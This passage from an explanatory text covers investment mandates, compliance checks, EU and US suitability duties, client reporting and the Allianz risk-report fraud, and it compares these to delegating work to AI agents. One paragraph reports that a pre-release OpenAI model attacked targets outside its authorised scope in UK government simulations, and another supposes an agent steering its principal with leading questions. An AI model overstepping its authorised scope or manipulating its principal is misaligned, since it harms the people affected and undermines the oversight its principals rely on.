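Western Asset settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to distribute about $10 million to the clients and pay penalties of $1 million each to the SEC and the Labor Department. NYU Law's *Western Asset Management Company*, a record of the SEC's order, lists $8.1 million for the firm to give up and $1.5 million in interest. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Legg Mason unit agrees to $21 million fraud settlement*, insurance was to cover most of the sanctions, which presumably weakened the deterrent.

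A second settlement announced on the same day shows how a firm can cure a breach unfairly. During the financial crisis, credit-rating downgrades left some of Western Asset's clients with mortgage securities that their guidelines no longer allowed, and other clients wanted their money back. Because the firm thought market prices were too low, it arranged for brokers to buy the securities and immediately resell them to clients who could still hold them. This avoided about $12.4 million in trading costs. But the firm set the price at what buyers were bidding instead of halfway between the bid and the asking price, so the buying clients got the whole saving and the selling clients missed out on about $6.2 million.

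Checking each account against its own limits would not reveal a problem with that outcome, since every account could end up compliant. The SEC brought another case against the firm in June 2026, also concerning fairness between clients (NYU Law, *Western Asset Management Company, LLC*). According to FX News Group's *Western Asset Management to pay $100M penalty in connection with SEC settlement*, the SEC found that the firm had failed to implement its policies on reallocations and to supervise its former co-chief investment officer properly. The firm settled without admitting the findings.

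### Training software to comply

When software chooses the investments, developers can train it to stay within the limits, or let it propose anything and have separate software correct the proposal. Yıldız and colleagues compared these approaches using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error.

Their software divided money every day among five share funds, three bond funds and two commodity funds. The researchers trained it on prices from 2005 to 2020 and tested it on prices from January 2021 to May 2026. A statistical model labelled each day as a rising market, a falling market or a crisis, and the mandate's six rules changed with the label. No fixed portfolio could satisfy the mandate in all three conditions. In a rising market, for instance, the portfolio had to hold between 40% and 80% in shares, but in a crisis it could hold at most 30% in shares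 and needed at least 30% in bonds and 15% in commodities.

Some versions of the software learned only to earn returns. Another version also lost some reward whenever it broke a rule, so it could learn to accept a breach if the extra return was worth more than the penalty. Yıldız and colleagues' own method scores compliance separately. For a rule that sets a maximum, it calculates

slack = τ − g(w)

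where w is the list of portfolio weights, g(w) is the quantity that the rule limits, such as the total in shares, and τ is the maximum. The slack is negative if the portfolio breaks the rule. The method combines the slacks on all six rules into a score between 0 and 1 that approximates the probability of compliance. It averages this score over eight portfolios sampled from the software's current strategy, which gives P̂, and then training minimises

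L = L_return − λ log P̂

Here L_return is the ordinary training loss, and λ sets how much compliance matters. The combined loss still adds returns and compliance, so it doesn't strictly rule out trading one for the other. But the second term directly indicates which way to shift the weights, and it rises steeply as compliance becomes unlikely.

The table's figures for the learned versions are averages over five training runs. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its volatility, so a higher figure means more return per unit of risk.

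| Approach | Days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for returns | 96.2% | 115.7% | 0.76 |
| The same, with the market label | 97.9% | 92.2% | 0.69 |
| Penalty for breaches | 33.4% | 58.7% | 0.74 |
| Yıldız and colleagues' method | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| A tenth in each fund, never changed | 7.2% | 69.5% | 0.88 |
| Simple allocator forced into the permitted set | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 |

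The fall from about 97% to 4.8% shows that software can learn most of a mandate. It is less impressive compared with the portfolio that kept a tenth in each fund, which broke the rules only on the 97 crisis days. The trained software did much better on those days, breaking the rules on about 25% of them, but it also broke them on roughly 3% of the other days.

The simple allocator started with a tenth in each fund and moved the weights into the permitted set for that day's market label. It never broke a rule, and its Sharpe ratio was higher than that of every constrained policy the researchers trained. The trained policies had no advantage in returns to make up for their breaches. The test covered one set of funds in one period and left out trading costs, so it doesn't show that the allocator is a good investor.

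Giving compliance more weight in training lowered the breach rate to about 5% but no further. This was partly because the software was slow to sell shares when a crisis began and slow to buy them back afterwards. The researchers attributed about a third of the crisis breaches to lag in the market label.

Yıldız and colleagues accept that a real fund would still need an outside check, and they see training as a way to reduce the correction needed. When their software broke a limit on shares, bonds or commodities, it typically did so by 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 20 for software trained only for returns. A smaller correction keeps more of the software's original decision, which is a good reason to use both training and an outside check.

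They also found that perfect compliance can hide a failure. When they loosened the rules enough for one portfolio to satisfy them in all three market conditions, breaches fell to zero. But the software almost stopped adjusting to the market, reallocating only 7% as much between conditions as before. A client who wanted the portfolio to respond to crises could not tell from a clean compliance record that it had almost stopped responding.

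### Repairing portfolios from outside

In *BiasMix-Finance*, Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested outside correction on portfolios drafted by language models. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B to divide an investor's money among 16 funds. The investor was cautious, moderate or aggressive, and each profile had caps on volatility, fees, concentration and the amount in any one fund or sector. The prompts also pushed the models towards common mistakes, for example by telling them to strongly prefer a technology fund.

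Each model handled 21 test scenarios under three styles of prompting. Of the 189 drafts, 127 (67.2%) broke at least one cap, including every draft for the cautious investor. Asking a model to criticise its own draft, or picking the most compliant of five drafts, tended to reduce breaches but didn't eliminate them.

When a draft w₀ broke a cap, separate software looked for the closest portfolio in the permitted set C. Apart from a small extra term that favours lower risk, it solved

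w* = arg min ‖w − w₀‖², with w in C

After this repair, no portfolio broke a cap, which is almost guaranteed because the software may only choose compliant portfolios. The size of its changes to the drafts is more informative. The median distance between a draft and its repaired version was 0.066, equivalent to moving 4.7% of the money from one fund to another. For the cautious investor, the average distances were equivalent to moving between about 16% and 33%.

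One draft put a cautious investor's entire portfolio into a broad American bond fund. The cap for any one fund was 25%, so the repair had to move at least three quarters of the money. After a change that large, the caps have largely replaced the model's advice, and a person should probably review the result before anyone trades. The cap itself is also questionable here, because it treats a fund that owns thousands of bonds as a single risky holding, and repair software enforces a limit whether or not it was well chosen.

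The prompts in this experiment were designed to provoke breaches, so the 67.2% figure doesn't estimate how often language models break limits in ordinary use. The experiment also didn't measure returns or test whether the repaired portfolios were still what investors wanted.

*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that turns a client's own words into limits. The system manages a simulated $1 million portfolio of large American companies. If the client chooses "balanced", the portfolio can hold at most 20 companies, with no more than 10% in any one. If the client writes a description instead, such as "a cautious retiree", a language model selects limits of the same kind and gives a confidence level. Another model then proposes a portfolio, and ordinary software adjusts it to fit the limits.

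Five models proposed 90 portfolios under the balanced mandate, and all 90 met both caps before any adjustment. In 24 of them the largest holding was exactly 10%, which suggests that the models were using the limit rather than staying below it by luck. The models had no direct access to a separate cap on hard-to-trade shares, and the software still had to reduce holdings in 37 portfolios to meet it. The two weakest models produced 33 of those 37.

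The models probably did better here than in *BiasMix-Finance* because the limits were simpler and nothing in the prompts encouraged the models to breach them. A model can see a 10% holding in its own proposal, but it needs a fairly long calculation to tell whether the portfolio's volatility exceeds 6%. The result is also narrow, since all 90 portfolios were for the same date and mandate, and Cai and colleagues warn against assuming that models would comply with tighter limits.

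The ready-made mandate left out the harder job of interpreting free text. If the model's confidence in its interpretation is low, or the client's text is contradictory, the system flags the problem and uses the balanced limits. A cautious retiree could therefore get a 10% cap on each company instead of the conservative 5% cap. Asking the client would be safer. Even the conservative setting requires only 10% in cash, so the retiree could lose 30% without a breach if shares fell by a third.

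### AI agents as compliance checkers

AI agents could also do some of the compliance staff's work. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) includes a group of 40 tasks in which an agent must decide whether a portfolio complies with its mandate and which limits it breaks. Eight models scored an average of 0.597 out of 1 on these tasks, and 0.775 when they also had a package of written procedures and tested programs. These scores combine the overall verdict with accuracy on each limit, so they are not the percentage of portfolios judged correctly. The agents did worse when they had to propose trades to cure a breach, scoring 0.438 without the package and 0.558 with it.

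These are poor results for a job that consists largely of arithmetic. The researchers produced the correct answers with ordinary software, and a firm could use the same kind of software for its checks. Some agents ran out of steps or submitted unusable answers, which probably also lowered the scores, but a firm couldn't rely on a checker that failed in those ways. The benchmark is also limited because it uses artificial portfolios of 30 American companies, and each model attempted each task only once under each condition.

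A language model may be more useful for turning a mandate into coded rules. In another group of tasks, agents translated a plain-language mandate into settings for a program that builds portfolios, and scored 0.803 without the package and 0.872 with it. However, the scoring accepted any number within 20% of the correct one, so an agent could have coded a 5% limit as 5.9% and still got full marks. A compliance department would have to treat that as an error, because the software would allow breaches every day.

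Language models could also help with the step that Western Asset's staff missed. A model could read a new security's offering documents and highlight any sentence about who may buy it. A person could then check that sentence before anyone changed the label. This would be much faster than staff reading every document in full, although the model might still miss a restriction.

### When an outside check is enough

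Outside checks work so well in these experiments because most of the rules depend only on the portfolio's weights. The software can calculate the weights an order would produce before anyone trades. If the fund is too small to move prices, other traders' reactions don't change those weights. The software can then check whether the resulting portfolio complies, and find the nearest one that does, without using the manager's reasons for the trade.

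Even in finance, some rules don't fit this description. Volatility caps and tracking-error limits depend on estimates that can be wrong. Rules about eligible securities depend on labels, which can also be wrong, as Western Asset's clients discovered. In both cases the software may apply the rule correctly to bad information.

Breaches of rules about language are even harder to detect and correct. Suppose the scholarship fund's secretary tells an AI agent not to promise anyone a grant, and the agent writes to an applicant, "We look forward to supporting you in September." No formula can determine whether that is a promise. Another AI model could review the email, but it might misread it too. There is also no obvious way to find the closest permitted email and send that instead, so the sensible correction is to hold the message for the secretary.

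Something like a passive breach can happen here too. An email that gives the correct deadline becomes misleading if the trustees later move it. No check before sending could have caught this, so somebody needs a record of who received the old date.

The secretary should therefore rely on outside enforcement for rules that are easy to check mechanically, such as a spending cap or a list of files the agent may open. For rules that need interpretation, the agent's training matters more, because any outside check will miss some breaches. If the agent breaks a rule in 5% of its emails and a separate reviewer catches nine out of ten of those, about five bad emails in every 1,000 would still go out. The number could be higher if the agent and the reviewer make the same mistakes, which is quite likely if both use similar models.

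Recent tests give good reason not to rely on training alone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its authorised scope without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. These percentages count completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater ability. The tests also didn't measure how often the released model would do this with its safeguards on.

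OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026, but shelved it after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer can hold back a model, but the scholarship fund's secretary can only choose among those already released. The secretary would be safer giving the agent a payment card with £100 on it than giving it the fund's main card and an instruction to spend no more than £100.

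## Suitability and what the manager must know about the client

A manager can obey every written limit and still invest a client's money badly, because the limits may not fit the client. Suppose a surgeon retires at 65 with savings of £600,000 and needs to draw £25,000 a year from them in today's money. His mandate permits up to 80% in shares, and the manager holds exactly that. Shares then fall by a third while his other investments keep their value, so he loses £160,000. At a steady return of 2% a year above inflation, the original £600,000 would have lasted until he was about 98, but the remaining £440,000 will run out when he is about 87.

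Compliance software would flag nothing, since the manager never exceeded 80%. The mistake was setting the limit at 80% without comparing it with what the surgeon needs to live on. Many countries therefore also impose a duty of suitability. The manager must first learn about the client's objectives, finances, capacity for loss, knowledge and experience, and then make decisions that fit them.

### What EU law requires the manager to find out

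The EU's main law on investment services is a 2014 directive, MiFID II. Article 25(2) requires a firm to obtain the necessary information about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance) before providing advice or discretionary management. According to a summary by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, the firm must then make suitable recommendations to the client or suitable decisions on the client's behalf.

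Article 54 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires the firm to have a reasonable basis for believing that a transaction meets the client's objectives, that the client could afford the possible losses, and that the client knows enough to understand the risks. A transaction that fails any one of these conditions is unsuitable. The surgeon may have wanted a lot of shares and understood them well, but he couldn't afford the loss.

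How much a firm must ask a client depends on the service. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2022) list facts that can matter, such as a new child, an insecure job or a plan to buy a house. If an investment is hard to sell, the firm must also learn how long the client is prepared to hold it. A client who grants discretion can know less about individual investments than one who takes advice, because the firm makes the decisions. The client should still understand the portfolio's overall risks, and the firm needs a very clear picture of the client.

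A manager who makes 2,000 trades a year can't interview the client before each one. ESMA therefore lets the firm judge each trade against the strategy in the mandate, provided the agreement describes a suitable strategy in enough detail. If the manager later wants to do something the mandate forbids, such as moving from shares to bonds, the firm must discuss it with the client, reassess suitability and agree a new mandate. This is practical, but any mistake in the original assessment carries over to every later trade.

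Clients may also disagree, like the couple who wanted different things from their family's wealth. ESMA tells firms in this position to use the weakest finances, the least knowledge and the most conservative objectives in the group, or to decline the work. Averaging the clients' profiles would probably break the rules. The cautious approach works if the spouses differ only in how much risk they want. It doesn't settle this couple's disagreement, because a government bond is safe for the husband's income but risky for the wife's purchasing power.

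### Unreliable and missing answers

Clients make mistakes about themselves, so Article 54 requires firms to take reasonable steps to check that the information they collect is reliable. ESMA wants firms to replace self-assessment with factual questions wherever they can. A firm should ask how large a loss the client would accept over a given period, rather than whether the client feels comfortable with risk. It should ask about income and debts rather than whether the client has enough money to invest. Firms should also look for contradictions, such as a cautious client with very ambitious goals, and contact the client to resolve them.

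A firm that wants to sell an expensive product could persuade a client to report a higher tolerance for risk so that the product appears suitable. ESMA recommends that firms look for client profiles that changed shortly before a trade and refer these cases to their control staff. An AI agent could create a similar problem by asking its principal leading questions until the principal approved what the agent already planned to do.

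Firms that provide continuing services, such as discretionary management, need procedures to keep client information up to date. A firm can generally rely on what the client said, unless it knows or should know that the information is clearly out of date, wrong or incomplete. If the surgeon mentions on the phone that he is about to lend his daughter £150,000, the manager can no longer rely on last year's questionnaire.

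If a firm doesn't obtain the necessary information, Article 54(8) forbids it to recommend anything, and ESMA's guidelines state that it cannot provide discretionary management either. A signed disclaimer doesn't lift these restrictions, because the firm remains responsible for the suitability assessment.

### Automated services

The same rules apply to "robo-advice", meaning advice or portfolio management delivered through an automated system. Under *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, the British version of Article 54, automation does not change the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

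Automation makes some suitability checks harder. ESMA warns that people may be more likely to overestimate their knowledge when they answer questions on a screen than when they speak to a person. In its guidelines, ESMA asks firms to consider whether their questionnaires flag inconsistent answers and whether clients can reach a human for help. Firms should explain how much humans are involved and tell clients that their answers may be the only basis for the investments. They must also document and test the algorithm, control changes to it, and be ready to suspend the service if an error is likely to produce unsuitable advice. The staff who define the algorithm should understand its logic well enough to review the results.

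In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on a directive that would have relaxed part of the assessment. Advisers would no longer have had to assess a client's knowledge and experience before recommending simple, diversified and cost-efficient products, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*. The European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026) assumed that the new rules would apply from July 2029. But the European Parliament rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286 on 12 November 2026, as Arthur Cox's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) reports. Members can still propose amendments and vote again, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger*, so the relaxation may return in some form.

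### The American route to the same duty

In the United States, a discretionary manager's duty to know the client comes mainly from its fiduciary duty as an investment adviser. The SEC explained in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) that an adviser must act in the client's best interest, and can't do that without a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. For an individual, the adviser must learn about the person's finances, experience and goals. For an institution, the mandate largely determines how much the adviser has to ask. The scholarship fund's bond manager would need to understand what the trustees want from their bonds, but not necessarily from the rest of the fund.

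The CFA Institute's *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Individual Investors* (2010) distinguishes a fiduciary standard, which puts the client's interests first, from a suitability standard, which requires only that recommendations fit what the adviser knows of the client's circumstances. If two funds suited the surgeon equally well but one cost twice as much, an adviser bound only by the suitability standard could recommend either. The EU's suitability rules are stricter, because firms must compare the cost and complexity of equivalent products and justify choosing a more expensive one. In practice, the EU's rules are therefore closer to a fiduciary standard than the word "suitability" suggests.

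### Willingness to take risk and capacity to bear loss

The surgeon is a keen amateur investor, and he tells the manager that a 30% loss wouldn't bother him. That describes his willingness to take risk, but his capacity to bear loss depends on his finances. To draw £25,000 a year until he is 90, he needs about £488,000 at the same 2% real return, so he can afford to lose about £112,000, or 19%.

Suppose the manager wants the portfolio to survive a fall of F in share prices. If W is the largest loss the client is willing to accept and C is the largest loss the client can afford, the most the portfolio can hold in shares is

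s = min(W, C) / F

With F at one third, the surgeon's willingness would allow 90% in shares, but his capacity allows only about 56%. Article 25(2) requires the investments to fit both, so the lower figure applies, and the 80% limit in his mandate was too high.

His sister, who is 40, has the opposite problem. She lives on her salary and has inherited £600,000 that she won't need for 25 years. She could afford to lose a third of it, but she says she would sell everything if it fell by more than 10%. The formula gives her 30% in shares. If shares return 8% a year and bonds 4%, she would have about £2.1 million after 25 years, compared with £2.8 million if she held 60% in shares. The manager should explain this to her, and she may change her mind. But if she would really sell in a crash, holding 60% in shares could leave her with less than the cautious portfolio would.

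Capacity is easier to check because it depends on facts like debts and spending. For this reason, the CFA Institute recommends starting from known liabilities. It recommends using interviews or questionnaires to learn how the client would cope emotionally with losses. In one of its fictitious examples, the adviser records after an interview that a couple could not tolerate losing more than 33% in any 12 months.

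There is some evidence that people's answers to risk questions predict their behavior. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Individual Risk Attitudes*, studied about 22,000 Germans who rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Those with higher ratings were more likely to own shares, smoke and work for themselves. In a separate experiment with 450 adults, the ratings predicted who would choose a lottery over a safe payment when real money was at stake.

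Predicting how much risk a particular investor will take is harder. Klement's *Investor Risk Profiling* (2015), a review for the CFA Institute's research foundation, concluded that standard questionnaires typically explain less than 15% of the variation in how much investors hold in risky assets. Some of the remaining variation may reflect advisers rather than clients. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues found in *Retail Financial Advice* (2017) that the identity of a Canadian client's adviser explained more about the portfolio's risk than the client's risk tolerance, age, time horizon and financial sophistication did. Advisers tended to give clients portfolios that resembled their own.

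Clients' answers to risk questionnaires also change with the market. Hoffmann, Post and Pennings (2013), in *Individual Investor Perceptions and Behavior During the Financial Crisis*, combined monthly surveys of Dutch brokerage clients with records of their trades. The clients' risk tolerance fell in the worst months of the crisis and later recovered, but on the whole they didn't move to safer portfolios. A manager who had sold their shares because of those answers would have done what most of them chose not to do. A questionnaire is therefore a poor basis for an automatic decision, though it is a reasonable way to start a conversation about risk.

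### From the client to the manager to the AI

If a manager uses AI to choose investments, what the client told the manager must also reach the AI system. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) treats this as two successive delegations, from the client to the manager and from the manager to the AI system. The manager is therefore both the client's agent and the AI's principal.

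The client first tells the manager some of what is relevant. The manager turns this, along with the mandate and the firm's own costs and commercial aims, into a specification for the AI, which then recommends a portfolio and a level of service. Kurz and colleagues split the total error into three parts:

F(a⁰) − F(aˣ) = [F(a⁰) − F(aᴰ)] + [F(aᴰ) − F(aᵀ)] + [F(aᵀ) − F(aˣ)]

The function F scores a choice against the original mandate and the full facts. Here a⁰ is the best choice given all the facts, aᴰ is the best choice given only what the client disclosed, aᵀ is the choice that follows from the manager's specification, and aˣ is the choice the AI recommends. The three brackets measure errors of disclosure, translation and execution.

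A disclosure error is a reason to ask the client more questions, and a translation error is a reason to review the manager's specification. Testing the AI can reveal an execution error. Calculating the disclosure error, however, requires facts that the client withheld. A researcher who invents the client knows these facts, but a firm may learn them only later, for example when a hidden debt falls due.

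In the main example, an entrepreneur has sold a business and wants to invest €4 million, but may have to pay a debt within a year. Kurz and colleagues rate each of the three available portfolios for return and liquidity, then multiply the two ratings.

| Portfolio | Cash available within a year | Return × liquidity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0.4 million | 9 × 2 | 18 |
| B | €1.2 million | 6 × 6 | 36 |
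| C | €2.0 million | 3 × 9 | 27 |

If the debt is €0.2 million, all three portfolios can cover it, and B is best. If it is €1.8 million, only C can cover it. But if the entrepreneur hasn't disclosed the amount, the AI receives the same input in both cases, so it must respond in the same way, and no single portfolio is best for both. A more capable model wouldn't solve this, because it still wouldn't know the amount.

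The AI could choose C, which covers either debt, but the client then gets a score of 27 instead of 36 if the debt is small. Kurz and colleagues instead have the system ask for the amount. If the client refuses to answer, the system withholds its recommendation and refers the case to a human adviser. For advice, this matches the EU rule. Swiss law requires only that the firm warn the client that it cannot assess suitability, so a firm that always withholds its recommendation is stricter there than it has to be.

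The AI also has to balance the client's interests against the manager's. Kurz and colleagues want the specification to state both sets of interests, with a weight between them that a reviewer can check. They argue that the manager's interests will influence the service even if they are left unstated, for instance through which options the manager offers. Legal duties and the mandate's limits come first, so the weight applies only to choices that satisfy them.

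Suppose portfolio B with an ordinary review scores 1 for the client and 0.5 for the manager, while portfolio C with a cheaper, template-based review scores 0.75 and 1. If the mandate gives the client's score a weight of 0.75, B scores higher overall, at 0.875 to C's 0.8125. If the manager's specification mistakenly gives the client's score a weight of 0.5, the AI calculates 0.75 for B and 0.875 for C, and recommends C. Under the mandate's weights, that choice loses 0.0625. The entire loss comes from the error in translating the mandate into the specification, which the AI followed exactly.

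### What the simulation found

Kurz and colleagues then built four more detailed mandates, covering a business sale, a retirement, a debt in a foreign currency and a fortune concentrated in a few holdings. Each had an original and a corrected version of the client's liabilities, so there were eight decisions in total. With complete information, the optimiser made the intended choice in all eight.

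When the researchers deleted the client's liabilities from the specification, two of the eight recommendations left the client with too little cash. Deleting the manager's terms led to two recommendations that needed more staff time than the firm had. Changing the client's weight to 0.35 altered four choices, but all four still satisfied every limit in the original mandate.

The number of errors is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen, because the researchers chose both the cases and the deletions. The four altered choices are the most useful result. Compliance checks would have passed all of them, so someone would have to compare the specification with the mandate to find the mistake.

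The stated weights were also misleading. In six of the eight decisions, the correct weights led to a more expensive level of service than was best for the client. This cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264 by the study's measure and earned the manager between €3,062 and €10,381. In the foreign-currency case, the client's weight was 0.85, but the study measured the manager's gains on a finer scale, so one euro for the manager counted the same as €1.76 for the client. A client who agreed to a weight of 0.85 would probably not expect a euro for the manager to count for more than a euro for them.

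The quality of the recommendations also depended on the accuracy of the forecasts behind them. When the researchers applied the actual exchange rates and interest rates of 2022, clients were on average about €78,000 worse off than they would have been with a reference service that held cash. The manager earned about €8,800 more than it would have from that service.

The researchers invented all the mandates, preferences, service costs and future growth scenarios. The paper appeared in the *Swissi AI Journal*, which belongs to the institute where the lead authors work, and access to the underlying records is restricted. Readers can check the paper's logical points by hand, but independent researchers would need to repeat the simulation with real mandates before a firm relied on its figures.

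### Ask, hold or infer

A mandate for an AI agent will often not cover something that affects the agent's next action. The agent can ask its principal, hold off, or infer an answer and continue. Suitability rules favour asking when a fact is necessary and holding off if the client doesn't answer, with limited room for inference. ESMA lets firms fill in parts of a questionnaire from a client's past trades, but only if the data are objective and reliable and the client can correct the result. Firms should not guess a client's experience. An AI agent could similarly tell its principal what it has inferred before acting on it.

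Holding off on new investments is fairly safe, because the custodian keeps the client's money in the meantime. Waiting can do more harm elsewhere. If an applicant to the scholarship fund asks on Friday whether a late reference will count, and the deadline is Monday, she could lose the grant if the agent doesn't answer for a week. The agent should at least reply that the secretary will decide and that she should send the rest of her application on time.

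Asking has costs too, since a secretary who gets 50 questions a day might as well write the letters. If p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

pL > c

Suppose an applicant asks whether a grant can pay for an £800 laptop, and the fund's policy doesn't mention equipment. The agent is 90% sure the trustees would agree. A wrong promise would cost the fund £800, so guessing has an expected cost of £80. Asking takes perhaps £2 of the secretary's time, so the agent should ask. But if it is unsure whether to sign off with "Kind regards" or "Yours sincerely", it should just pick one.

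Kurz and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this rule, in which the system asks a question if one of the possible answers would improve its choice by more than a set amount. They also found that a system using this rule can fail to ask useful questions if it considers them one at a time. In one of their examples, neither of two answers would change the choice on its own, so the system would ask neither question, but the two answers together raised the best available score from 4 to 100.

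These rules also assume that the agent notices the gap. Two studies from 2025 suggest that models often didn't. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues) removed details from programming tasks and let AI agents question a simulated user. The agents did much better when they asked, but had trouble telling incomplete instructions from complete ones. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang) tested whether models could identify the one missing fact needed to solve a problem. The models did well on simple mathematics but were right only about 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Models that could solve a complete problem could not always tell what was missing from an incomplete one.

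In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models their instructions either all at once or a little at a time. Average performance was 39% lower with gradual instructions, partly because the models assumed missing details early on and then relied too much on their first attempts. This is worrying for a system that manages money, because a client's circumstances also usually emerge gradually.

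Newer agents may be better at this. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, though this doesn't show that it asked about the right things.

The AI agents in Kurz and colleagues' tests reached the correct decision in all 32 cases with each of three differently worded sets of instructions, including the four cases that required them to hold. One set led the agents to ask 26 questions instead of 20 without improving their decisions, and the extra questions would have cost clients €450. But the researchers had told the agents which facts were necessary and who could supply them, so the agents never had to work out for themselves what was missing.

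The scholarship fund's secretary could provide a similar list. The agent might need an applicant's age, school and household income on file before emailing them to say they are ineligible. Ordinary software could then hold the email if any of these were missing, even if the agent hadn't noticed. The list wouldn't help the bereaved applicant, since the secretary is unlikely to have thought of such a case. The agent could still learn of the bereavement by asking every late applicant an open question, such as whether anything had prevented them from applying on time.

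## Reporting, review and dismissal

A discretionary manager normally makes a trade before the client hears about it. The client therefore supervises by reading reports, asking questions and, if the answers are bad enough, ending the mandate. All of this depends on information produced by someone else, often the manager.

### What clients receive and when

Article 60 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/565 normally requires a manager to send retail clients (those who don't count as professional investors) a statement every three months. The statement lists every holding and its value, the cash, income, fees and each trade, and compares the portfolio's performance with the benchmark if the manager and client have agreed on one.

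If a client chooses to hear about each trade by the next business day, the firm usually needs to send a full statement only once a year. If the mandate allows borrowing, the firm must send the statement every month. A firm can replace the quarterly statement with an online system, but only if it has evidence that the client looked at a valuation at least once that quarter. This condition is sensible because a client can't use an unread report to supervise the firm.

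Because a portfolio can fall sharply between quarterly reports, Article 62 also requires firms to notify clients of losses. In the EU's wording, reproduced by Better Regulation, the firm must tell the client when the portfolio has fallen by 10% from its value at the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. It must do so by the end of the business day on which the portfolio crosses the threshold. ESMA (2016) said that firms must therefore value the portfolio at least once a day. ESMA (2017) later said that firms and clients are not allowed to agree on a higher threshold.

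If the scholarship fund started a quarter at £3 million, its trustees would get a notice when it fell to £2.7 million and another at £2.4 million. If 60% of the fund were in shares and the value of its bonds didn't change, share prices would have to fall by about 17% to trigger the first notice. But the starting value resets every quarter, so a portfolio that lost 9% in each of four quarters would be down 31% without triggering a notice, although the quarterly statements would show the losses.

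The UK government abolished this notice from 18 January 2023 as part of a package of financial deregulation called the Edinburgh Reforms, as Burges Salmon's *Government removes MiFID II's 10% depreciation reporting rule* explains. The notice remains in EU law for now because in November 2026 the European Parliament rejected the directive that would have deleted it. Lawmakers wanted to delete it because they thought it might lead to panic selling, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026).

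The worry about panic selling is reasonable. A client also learns little about the manager from the notice, because in a crash almost every client with a lot of shares will get one. The notice would be more useful if it included the benchmark's fall over the same period. Trustees who learned that their fund had lost 10% while the benchmark lost 3% would have a good reason to call the manager that day.

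### Who produces the figures

Under Article 63, the firm that holds a client's assets must send its own statement of them at least quarterly. Trustees with a separate custodian therefore get two lists of holdings and can compare them. If one firm both holds and manages the assets, the regulation lets it combine the statements, which leaves the trustees without a second firm's list to compare.

Even when the two lists match, the trustees learn only some of what they want to know. The table shows where the main figures usually come from. An administrator is a firm that keeps an investment fund's accounts and calculates its value.

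| Figure | Usual source | How the client can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings and cash | Custodian | Compare with the manager's list |
| Price of a listed share | Stock exchange | Look it up |
| Value of an asset that rarely trades | Manager or administrator | Hire an outside valuer |
| Return and tracking error | Custodian, consultant or manager | Recalculate from values and cash flows |
| Estimated loss in a crash | A risk model | Run another model on the same holdings |
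| Reasons for the results | Manager | Ask questions and compare the answers with the trades |

The figures further down the table tend to depend more on judgement and are harder for the client to check. In one of the CFA Institute's sample policies, the custodian calculates tracking error for each manager as well as listing the holdings. In another, the custodian prepares monthly performance reports, but the chief investment officer reviews and approves them before the investment committee sees them. The officer may have hired the managers covered by those reports. The committee would be safer receiving the custodian's version directly, with the officer's comments attached.

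### Altered risk reports at Allianz

Allianz Global Investors U.S., a subsidiary of the German insurer Allianz, ran a group of funds called Structured Alpha. The funds traded options, mostly on a share index, and earned income by selling other investors protection against large market movements. The managers promised to spend part of that income on protecting the funds against a crash. According to the SEC, about 114 institutional investors, including teachers' pension funds, put in roughly $11 billion.

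The managers then bought cheaper protection than they had promised, and it would pay out only after a much larger fall. The investors' risk reports should have revealed this, because they estimated how much the funds would lose in a crash. Another Allianz company calculated those estimates, but the managers could edit the reports before sending them to investors. In one report they changed an estimated loss of 42.15% to 4.15% by deleting the 2. They also changed a one-day loss of 18.26% to 9.26% in the performance data they sent to investors.

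Share prices crashed in early 2020, and the funds lost billions of dollars. In May 2022 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and it and its parent agreed to pay investors more than $5 billion in compensation. According to the US Department of Justice, nobody in the firm's compliance or control functions had checked that the managers were buying the protection they had promised.

Separate custody would have exposed Madoff, whose trades had never happened. It was much less useful here because the funds' options were real, and the forged figures were estimates of future losses, which custodians don't normally record. Investors in a pooled fund also own a share of the fund rather than its individual holdings, so their own custodians would have recorded the fund but not its options. Studying the altered report every quarter would only have made a diligent trustee more confident in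 a false number. To catch the fraud, someone independent had to recalculate the loss from the list of options, or the company that produced the risk reports had to send them straight to the investors.

### How long it takes to detect skill

Even honestly reported figures can be weak evidence of a manager's skill. Investors often summarise a manager's record with the information ratio, which is the average annual difference between the portfolio's return and the benchmark's, divided by the tracking error. A manager who beats the benchmark by 1 percentage point a year with a tracking error of 2 points has an information ratio of 0.5.

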